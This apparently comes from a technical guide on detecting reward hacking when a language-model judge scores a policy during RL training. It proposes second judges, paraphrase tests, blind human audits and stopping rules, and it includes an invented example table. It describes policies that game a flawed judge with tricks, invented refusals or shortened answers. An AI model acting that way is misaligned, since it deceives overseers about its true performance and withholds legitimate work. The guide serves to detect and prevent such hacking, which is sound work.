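The share of responses that reach the maximum length is worth tracking along with the average length. The endless rewrites in He and colleagues' examples would have raised that share. If responses get shorter, the policy may be writing less to avoid mistakes under a strict criterion.

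The second judge should come from a different model family and judge the same responses by the same criteria. It must never affect the reward, or the policy will learn to satisfy it too. Agreement between the two judges is reassuring but not conclusive, because both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 approved of the invented refusals.

Rewording the responses can reveal some of what both judges miss. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a judge that scored reasoning steps. The policy lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses. This test works for criteria about content but not for tone, because rewording can change the tone.

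People should check some responses that got a YES and some that got a NO, without seeing the verdicts. Wrong NOs can reveal a kind of good response that the policy is learning to avoid. With the YES rate, the two error rates also give an estimate of how many responses really comply:

compliance = YES rate × share of YES verdicts that are right + NO rate × share of NO verdicts that are wrong

| | Before training | Later |
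|---|---|---|
| YES rate | 60% | 90% |
| YES verdicts that are wrong | 10% | 30% |
| NO verdicts that are wrong | 15% | 20% |
| Estimated compliance | 60% | 65% |
| Estimated specificity | 85% | 23% |

In this invented run, the reward rose by 30 points but compliance rose by only 5. With 100 YES verdicts in each check, the margin of error is about 6 points when 10% of the verdicts are wrong and 9 points when 30% are, so the increase in wrong verdicts is clear. With only 20 verdicts in each check, the increase could easily be due to chance.

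The YES rate minus the estimated compliance rate measures how far the judge errs toward YES. Here it was 0 points before training and 25 later. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calls the equivalent measure the signed gap and recommends checking it before training. In its experiments, scores on one flawed automatic reward became nearly perfect while the true reward diverged from them. A policy trained with a language model as the judge did as well as one trained with an exact checker, so hacking isn't inevitable.

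A sensible rule is to stop training when the second judge's YES rate has been flat or falling for three checks, the first judge's rate is still rising, and people confirm that more of the YES verdicts are wrong. If people find the same trick in several responses, it is better to stop at once. The first judge's reward can't show when to stop, because in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs it peaked at or just before the final checkpoint, even when the panel's scores had peaked long before.

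They also found a signal that doesn't need a second judge. The policy writes responses with the criteria in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those responses would be without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, and it stops shrinking when learning stalls. In the four runs, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal is promising but needs testing on constraints such as tone.

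After stopping, the designer can add a criterion or a code check against the trick and resume from a version of the policy saved before the trick became common. If every rollout already contains the trick, they all get a NO on the new criterion, and with an all-or-nothing reward the policy has no better rollout to learn from.
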